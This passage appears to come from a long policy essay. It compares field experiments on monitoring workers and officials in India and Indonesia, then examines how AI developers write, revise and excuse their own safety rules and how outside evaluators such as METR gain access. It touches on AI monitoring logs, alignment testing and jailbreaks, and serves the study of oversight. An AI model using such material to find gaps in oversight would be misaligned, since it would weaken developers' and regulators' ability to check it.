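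Teachers seem to have responded to the money rather than the camera. A teacher who had worked only five days with five left in the month could not exceed the ten-day threshold for the bonus, so working those last days earned him nothing extra, although the camera still recorded them. Teachers who had missed the threshold were 19 percentage points more likely to work on the first day of the next month than on the last day of the current one. Those who had passed it showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues also modelled how teachers decide whether to work. With the bonus set to zero, their preferred versions of the model predict about 10 to 13 days of work a month, compared with about 13 in the control schools. They never tested cameras without the bonus, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that recording attendance would have achieved little by itself.

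Between September 2006 and September 2007, visitors found 72% of teachers present in camera schools and 61% in the others. Duflo and colleagues reasonably call this a very long-lasting effect, but the gap had roughly halved.

The cameras did not show the same decline. In the first months of 2007 they recorded 17.4 days of work a month, slightly more than before, out of roughly 22 that teachers could have worked. That is about 79%, well above the rate the visitors found. The photographs may have become a less reliable guide to who was at school, but the difference may also mean nothing, because the periods overlap only partly and Seva Mandir had just raised the bonus.

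The camera records were reliable at the start. On the 1,337 days for which the researchers had both a visit and camera data, the two agreed 80% of the time. In most of the other cases the school was open but the photographs were invalid, often because they were taken too close together. A teacher with valid photographs had left between taking them on only 4% of the days.

Exemptions were also hard to get. According to *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, neither teachers nor their supervisors could excuse absences. A teacher whose camera broke had to call within 48 hours and got credit for the first day only. A broken camera was therefore worth much less to a teacher than a broken clock was to a nurse in Udaipur. The teachers complained that a day of four hours and 55 minutes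 counted for nothing, but some also said that neighbours had stopped asking them to do other jobs during school hours, now that everyone knew the teachers would lose money.

### Fingerprint readers that saved work

Operation ASHA is a charity that treats tuberculosis in Indian cities. Patients must take several drugs for six months, and health workers are supposed to watch them swallow each dose. The workers earned a bonus for each new case they found, which gave them a reason to invent some.

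The charity randomly gave fingerprint readers to 34 of 65 areas, each with one health worker. Patients and workers both scanned their fingers, the data went to head office every day, and the system alerted the worker when a patient missed a dose. J-PAL's *On Track* (2020) reports the results after 12 to 14 months:

| | Without readers | With readers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who interrupted treatment | 7.3% | 5.5% |
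| Health worker present at a surprise visit | 59.8% | 66.9% |
| Worker's time at the centre per day | 117 minutes | 140 minutes |

The readers also cut the overreporting of new cases by 20% and the underreporting of interrupted treatments by 25%. They did not change cure rates, perhaps because so few patients dropped out in the first place.

Honest records cost the workers about 7% of their income, since they could no longer claim as many bonuses. The nurses had fought their system, but these workers' job satisfaction did not fall. J-PAL thinks this is because the readers did paperwork that workers had previously done by hand, such as going through treatment cards to find out who had missed a dose. The share of workers who worried about excessive workload halved.

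*Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* (Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons, 2019) describes the impact as "sustained over time", which holds for the year or so that the study lasted. J-PAL reports that more than 75% of centres were still using the readers five months after they arrived, so up to a quarter were not.

### Two regimes seen only once

In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began handing out cheques worth about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers, who needed the money before the monsoon to buy seed and hire labour. The agricultural officer in each subdistrict organised village meetings to distribute the cheques. For *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues worked with the state to tell 122 randomly chosen officers that a call centre would ring at least 100 of their farmers and report the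 answers to the officers and their superiors. Another 376 officers served as controls.

According to bank records, 69% of farmers in control areas cashed their cheques before the rains came. The announcement raised this share by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.8). By September, it had raised the share of farmers who had cashed a cheque at all by 1.3 points (0.6), from 83%. This change is small, but it cut the number of farmers who never got their money by 7.8%, and the calls cost only 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. Farmers without phones also benefited, although the call centre couldn't ring them.

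The officers must have worked harder because they expected the reports. No formal penalty or reward depended on the calls, and the reports went out in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. In a survey, only 28% of the chosen officers were sure that the scheme had started in their area, so clearer communication might have increased the effect.

This was a single season with an election approaching, and the officers had no chance to learn what happened to officers who got bad reports. Clinic staff in Karnataka and nurses in Udaipur also responded to monitoring at first, before they had discovered its consequences. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that officers would learn over time and might find unproductive ways to improve their ratings.

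Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In some villages, he raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. He measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent with independent engineers' estimates of what the road should have cost. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that audits reduced the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%.

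The agency that normally monitored these projects did the audits, and many people considered it corrupt. Its audits still worked, possibly because an official who expects to bribe an auditor has less to gain from stealing. But the experiment covered only one road per village, so it can't show whether officials and auditors would have started colluding by the third or fourth.

### Police reforms that station heads could drop

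A trial with the state police of Rajasthan compared reforms that needed continued help from middle managers with others that didn't. The police and researchers introduced several reforms at randomly chosen stations, out of 162 in the study (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *Can Institutions Be Reformed from Within?*). Two of them relied on the head of each station to keep them going. One placed community observers in the station, and the other rotated officers' duties and guaranteed them a weekly day off. Many heads let them lapse, and neither reform had a robust effect.

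Training courses, which the police could organise without the station heads, did improve the police's work. Visits by decoys who posed as crime victims and tried to register a case apparently improved it too. The station head couldn't cancel these visits or excuse an officer who had turned a decoy away.

Only the observers and decoys count as monitoring, and training differs from a duty rota in many other ways. Still, the rotas lapsed even though many constables would have welcomed them. A reform can therefore fail because it takes control away from a manager, even if the manager's staff would like it.

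### The regimes side by side

The table sets these cases beside the four regimes that decayed, changed little or survived only in part.

| Regime | Who ran it, and for whom | Who could excuse a breach | Automatic penalty | Independent check | Followed for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher cameras | A charity, for itself | Nobody, except for a broken camera | Yes | By researchers only | 30 months, then another year | Lasted, but weakened |
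| Tuberculosis fingerprints | A charity, for itself | Its managers | Partly, through bonuses | By researchers only | 12–14 months | Lasted |
| Telangana phone calls | A state department, for the state government | Senior officials | No | Yes, the calls | One season | Worked |
| Indonesian road audits | A government audit agency, for a national programme | The auditors, in practice | No | Yes, the audits | One road per village | Worked |
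| Police observers and rotas | Station heads, for the state police | Station heads | No | By researchers only | One survey before, one after | Lapsed |
| Udaipur clocks | A charity and health officials, for the district head | Health officials | No | None | About 14 months | Decayed |
| Karnataka readers | Clinics and local officials, for the state | Clinic doctors and local officials | No | Rare visits | About 16 months | Little change among doctors |
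| Jobs-scheme photographs | Village councils, for the national ministry | Block officials | Yes | Rare | No experiment | False records |
| Gujarat audits | The state regulator, under a court order | The regulator | No | In the trial only | Two years | Partly adopted |

Nine cases are too few to settle much about why some monitoring lasted. Schools got cameras and officers got calls by lottery, but regimes did not get interested sponsors or automatic penalties that way. The cases also differ in many ways at once, and only the camera scheme has results from more than two years after it began. The selection is unusual too, because an organisation that invites economists to test its monitoring probably cares about it more than most.

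The two Seva Mandir programmes come closest to a fair comparison. They involved the same charity, the same district and similar devices, and they began within three years of each other. But the teachers worked for the charity and the nurses for the government, and the programmes had different rules on exemptions and pay. Any of these differences could explain why only one lasted.

### An interested sponsor is not enough

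Every regime in the table had a sponsor who wanted it, including those that failed, so a sponsor's initial enthusiasm predicts very little about whether monitoring lasts. In Karnataka, the fingerprint readers were even the sponsor's own idea.

A better guide is whether the people who run the monitoring day to day have their own interest in making it work. Seva Mandir and Operation ASHA employed the people they monitored and wanted the work done, while Udaipur's health officials were enforcing someone else's scheme. The Indonesian audits are the main exception, since an agency with a poor reputation still reduced theft at least once.

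This explanation can easily become circular, because an observer may infer whether officials were interested from whether they enforced the rules. Signs of interest that don't depend on the result help avoid this. Seva Mandir, for example, had berated absent teachers for years before it bought a camera. When the formal evaluation ended, it kept using the cameras with the little money it had, and by 2009 it had begun extending them to all its schools.

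### Automatic penalties move the cheating elsewhere

Paying the teachers by formula worked well, and an automatic penalty doesn't depend on an official who might decline to apply it. But India's rural jobs scheme also tied wages to photographs, and false ones got through.

The two schemes differed in who had a reason to look at the photographs. Seva Mandir paid the teachers from its own budget, so a false photograph cost it money and left a school closed. In the jobs scheme, village councils checked the photographs, but the wages did not come out of their budgets. An automatic penalty needs a record that is hard to fake, because people can avoid the penalty only by tampering with the record or obtaining an exemption.

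The Telangana and Indonesia studies show that monitoring can also work without automatic penalties, but neither ran long enough to establish whether it would keep working.

### Independent checks matter most where records can lie

The Gujarat trial, the road audits and the calls to farmers all got information from someone other than the person being judged, and all three worked. But the two longest-lasting regimes in the table had no independent checks of their own. Seva Mandir, for example, relied on cameras and occasional visits by its own staff. Researchers also made surprise visits to its schools, but the consent forms promised teachers that the charity would not see the results.

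Backchecks would have helped even less in Karnataka, where officials ignored the records they had. Backchecks seem most useful where the regime's own records are easy to falsify and someone is ready to act on accurate ones. Gujarat met both conditions, at least for its dirtiest plants.

### Beneficiaries can report without organising

None of the successes depended on organised beneficiaries. Inviting more villagers to the Indonesian road meetings had little effect on average. Olken found that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three quarters of the spending. Villagers notice when their own wages don't arrive, but they have less reason to argue about gravel that belongs to everybody. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools, rather than local officials, distributed them.

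Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examine Olken's experiment and reach a more hopeful conclusion about participation. It had a large effect in villages without an audit and none in villages with one. They argue that people leave monitoring to the auditors when there are any. If they are right, we can infer little from a weak average effect about what villagers can do when nobody else is monitoring.

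Telangana avoided the difficulty by phoning farmers individually. They didn't have to attend a meeting, risk annoying an official or persuade their neighbours to join them. They only had to spend about four minutes on the phone, and 22,127 of them did. Seva Mandir's pupils had the even simpler task of taking the photographs.

### What enforcement costs the people who do it

Cost only partly explains which monitoring lasted. Gujarat kept the cheap lottery and left out the costlier backchecks. But the teachers' cameras lasted even though they cost about $120 per teacher a year, roughly 40% of a salary, and inspections in Punjab declined even though the inspection app was cheap.

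Trouble with staff is an explanation that fits more of the cases. Officials in Karnataka feared losing their doctors, and those in Udaipur faced angry nurses. Station heads in Rajasthan would have lost control over who worked when. The tuberculosis workers lost some income, but they were also spared a tedious task, and their managers could now see which patients needed a visit.

Seva Mandir had an advantage that few governments share. Its teachers were local people on yearly contracts, with little political influence and many applicants for their jobs, so it could enforce the rule without much fear of losing teachers. It did not fire anybody during the evaluation, even though some were absent for almost entire months. Duflo and colleagues doubt that government teachers would accept daily photographs so easily. They suggest that if monitoring government teachers proves impossible, the state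 could hire more teachers on contracts like Seva Mandir's.

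## Exceptions and revisions in AI safety rules

In Seva Mandir's village schools, neither teachers nor supervisors could excuse an absence. The companies that train the most capable AI models have much more freedom. They write many of the detailed safety rules themselves, often decide whether a rule applies to a particular model, and can rewrite it later. Some of this freedom is sensible, because researchers are still learning how to test these models. But the freedom also gives developers several equivalents of the exempt day.

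### What developers have to do

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to identify severe risks, test its models for them, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report serious incidents. The developer has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

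California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to large developers, which must also update their frameworks every year (ZwillGen, 2025).

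New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as the law firm Davis Polk puts it. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states require large developers to write down their own safeguards and keep to them, rather than prescribing a list, so much depends on what the companies write. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a detailed example. It sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards Anthropic plans at each one. Anthropic also promises in it to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and uses separate documents for legal requirements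 that differ from it, so not every promise in the policy is enforceable under state law.

### Who can decide that a safeguard is unnecessary

The table lists some of the clauses that let a developer off a requirement or let it decide that the requirement doesn't apply.

| Rule | What the developer can avoid | Operative words | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Outside testing of a new model | "similarly safe" to a model that complies | The developer, which must demonstrate it |
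| EU Code | Outside testing, if no qualified evaluator is available | No short formula | The developer, after a search |
| SB 53 | Reporting every three months on risks from internal use | "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer" | The developer, which must tell the state |
| Anthropic's policy | Keeping to the safeguards in its last risk report | "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Anthropic |
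| Anthropic's policy | The extra measures planned for AI-accelerated research | "if we determine" that the threshold is met | Anthropic |

Without the exception for similar models, a developer might need a full round of outside tests for every minor update. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, explains that the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, which can miss new abilities. Small differences could also add up. If each model scored 3% higher than its predecessor and served as the reference for the next, ten steps would raise the score by 34%. The Code limits this by requiring the reference model to have been through its own risk assessment.

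Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when a developer has used this exception. Signatories sometimes have to publish summaries of their safety documents, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are also exempt from this duty for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

The exception for developers that cannot find a suitable evaluator resembles the excuse of a broken clock in Udaipur, because a developer can help cause the problem that excuses it. It could offer evaluators a low fee, two weeks' notice or very strict secrecy terms, and then truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted. Under the Code, developers are expected to start searching early, for instance through a public call, which makes this harder.

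SB 53's flexible schedule seems less worrying, because the state would at least know if a developer proposed yearly summaries in place of quarterly ones. Anthropic's clause on deviations gives the public less warning. The company generally discloses departures from its described safeguards in the next risk report, so a lapse could go on for months before anyone outside the company learns of it.

### Telling revision from erosion

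Rules for a fast-moving technology have to change, and keeping a useless test for consistency would not make a developer safer. But rules erode when an organisation finds one inconvenient, weakens it and explains later. Both kinds of change produce a new version of the text, so outsiders have to judge a revision by how it came about.

When judging an exception, it helps to ask whether the organisation published its reason before it needed the exception, and whether anyone outside the organisation approved the exception. The exempt days in Udaipur fail the second test because nobody outside the health administration approved them.

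SB 53 requires very little of a large developer that makes a material change to its framework. The developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and it needs nobody's approval. Under its own slightly stricter rule, Anthropic publishes changes on or before the day they take effect. Its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a poorly reasoned exception would pass if its paperwork were in order.

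Anthropic also promises to try not to lower its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That describes erosion well, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has happened.

The test shows whether anyone had a chance to object to a change in time. It doesn't show whether the change is wise, because an outside body may approve a bad change and a company may make a good one without asking anybody.

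### Eight revisions in 21 months

Anthropic publishes a dated list of changes to its policy, usually with reasons. It revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The table shows some of the changes, and its last column is a judgement about whether each one requires more or less of Anthropic.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
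| October 2024 | Improvements to a model can accumulate for six months, not three, before a full assessment | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests by the time it reaches the current level | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | Looser |
| May 2025 | The security standard for dangerous models no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Looser |
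| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, and adds risk reports and public goals | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the list of changes | Stricter |
| July 2026 | AI-accelerated progress counts only if the overall pace has risen | The threshold should catch the start of rapid self-improvement | Looser |

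Anthropic narrowed this security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard. It argued that people seeking help with biological weapons would be more likely to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, than to steal the model, and that few employees were in a position to steal it. This argument is fair, and an independent body might well have accepted it. But Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard, and nobody outside the company could object beforehand.

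The July 2026 change also came a week before the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and had to judge whether the company had crossed the threshold. The new wording doesn't count it as a crossing if AI tools double the pace of research while other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue steadily instead of speeding up. A critic could reply that the staff would still depend on AI for half their progress and might understand less and less of it.

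The timing looks bad, but Anthropic listed the change in the risk report. Four months later it announced that it had met even the narrower threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it changed the definition to avoid meeting the threshold.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some developers have made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

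Anthropic went further in February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy required safeguards at each capability level to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not provide them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

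In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In Anthropic's defence, earlier versions had already given this kind of reason, warning that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But Anthropic conceded in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while developers with weak protections carried on. It also needed no outside approval to make the change.

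The current policy contains two commitments to delay. Both apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for AI-accelerated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained its own risks, it will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs.

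Neither of the new commitments applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, so a single developer can release Anthropic from its duty to delay. Yet Anthropic justified dropping the pause pledge partly by arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would otherwise "set the pace". That is a serious argument, since a pause by one company may do little good if the others continue.

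Anthropic also judges its rivals' safeguards itself, and accepts that it will often lack the information to do so confidently. As an internal check, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

### Laws that changed before they took effect

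Legislators also move deadlines. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

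The postponement passes the test fairly easily, because the Commission gave its reason eight months ahead and the European Parliament and the member states had to agree. But it left companies that had put off preparing better off than those that had spent money to be ready on time, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

New York changed the RAISE Act in a similar way. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they bring the act closer to California's law. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, they define a large developer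 by annual revenue of $500 million instead of computing power, which narrows the group of companies covered. Hochul gave her reason publicly and the legislature voted on the amendments, but a company no longer covered might be just as risky as before.

The federal government could override both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers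 of advanced AI.

A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but with much stronger federal powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Whether that would amount to erosion depends on how officials used the power to block.

Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive was still proposing what a federal law on frontier AI should contain.

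### A developer that ruled against itself

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, instead of granting itself an exemption. The disclosure appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the basis for this as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

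Anthropic meets this threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it will "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate. The second route also requires that automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling and that progress seems likely to speed up further. Double the rate means two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplies a measure of progress by g, then:

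**a year at double the rate multiplies it by g²**

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for 9-fold progress overall. A year at double that rate would bring 81-fold progress, not 18-fold.

The company had come close to this before. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In Anthropic's example, that would be about 76-fold progress, compared with the 81-fold required. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic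 had not crossed the threshold by then.

The figure was just under the limit, like the dust readings in Gujarat, but an outside reviewer had calculated it from Anthropic's own data. The company then declared the threshold met without waiting for observed progress to reach 2. The word "expect" allowed this. That wording matters because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened.

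A determination based on expectations is also harder to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. This would be a serious weakness if the company had used an undisclosed forecast to exempt itself. It is less troubling when the company rules against itself, and outside approval matters less here than for an exemption for the same reason.

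Anthropic may have had several motives for the admission. Since February, crossing a threshold no longer commits it to a pause, so the admission had less serious consequences than it would have had before. A company selling shares can also face legal claims if it leaves important facts out of its prospectus. In the first version of the filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned only that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and eight days later that it had. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests that the duty to inform investors contributed to the disclosure.

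The declaration triggered several of Anthropic's plans, including ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour. The company's own team should also become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that, by its own assessment, it reached a version of this last goal for biological and chemical weapons in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

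It is less clear whether the declaration also made an outside review compulsory. Anthropic must have one when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. But the day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Even if Anthropic expects future models to cross the threshold, no present model may count as highly capable. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

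Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its plans for the threshold did not require a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to development itself "both infeasible and undesirable". He presents Anthropic's voluntary actions, which he hopes to formalise over time, as first steps towards a law that would include audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. The July version of Anthropic's policy was still in force when the company updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), so it could end the pause without revising the policy.

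## Who selects, pays and admits the evaluators of AI models

An outside evaluator can catch a developer that interprets its own safety rules too generously. But developers mostly decide which evaluators to let in, what those evaluators may see and how much they may publish. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, takes no fees from the companies it assesses. That makes it more financially independent than the auditors that factories in Gujarat hired and paid, but it still needs the companies' permission to do its work.

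### How evaluators get in

METR is funded by donations and refuses money from AI companies and from the employees of frontier developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. AI companies do, however, give it large amounts of free *tokens*, the units of text they use to meter the use of their models.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, so taxpayers pay for their tests. Both have relied on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. An evaluator needs no such agreement when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. CAISI could test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025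 because anyone can download them.

Private firms have begun to do this work too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. These conditions are sensible, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet them.

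METR now publishes on better terms than it once did. Under some earlier arrangements, companies had to approve its reports before publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and none could veto the joint report. But each company could remove its own non-public information. Each could also withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication, so readers would not know if a fifth company had dropped out.

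METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons seems more harmful, because a company with poor safeguards might be embarrassed into improving them if readers could see that its rivals did better.

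### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

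Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

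A reader with only these figures would conclude that Anthropic had probably sped up, but could hardly tell whether its pace had risen slightly or nearly tripled. METR relied partly on evidence it could not publish when it settled on a factor of about two and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times.

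METR also compared Anthropic's public August report with a private version. The public report, as Brinsa recounts, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

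The number Anthropic published was its best guess and was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. That mattered because a factor of two was also Anthropic's own threshold for extra precautions. The correction also came late, as METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the cut-off date for the models it covered. In that time, a company moving at twice the old pace makes progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

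Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but it presumably had a fair idea of its own figures. A factory would have a similar advantage if it could tell an auditor, halfway through a visit, to skip one of the chimneys.

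### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Readers did not see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

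Redactions mattered much less in earlier work. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had left out of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. Deeper access seems to have made redaction a bigger problem, because evaluators now learn more that a company wants to keep from its rivals.

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential details because they could help its competitors speed up. This is plausible, because a rival that knew where Anthropic's progress came from, or what was holding it back, could save months of work, and a faster race is one of the dangers that METR was there to assess. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions, including the criticism of the August report.

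But removing passages for that reason also protects Anthropic's profits, and nobody independent decided which passages needed removing. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, states that the evaluators had not reviewed whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence.

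The finding was also not clearly bad news for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, since some investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. So the episode is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a clearly damaging finding, for example that one of its released models was unsafe.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions better justifies keeping the evidence from rivals than from public authorities. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

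A committee of politicians may not be the best place to disclose trade secrets, but White did not offer to show the evidence to the UK AI Security Institute instead. The institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, and White praised the company's cooperation with it.

### The case for taking the choice away from companies

Raji, Xu and colleagues warned of such problems in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), before most of today's frontier evaluations existed. They compared audit systems in fields such as finance, food and nursing homes to draw lessons for AI. Their AI examples mostly concern bias in hiring, advertising and face recognition software. They argue that if a company picks and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little about the results, the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from the company checking itself.

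One example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. It commissioned an audit and controlled its scope. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

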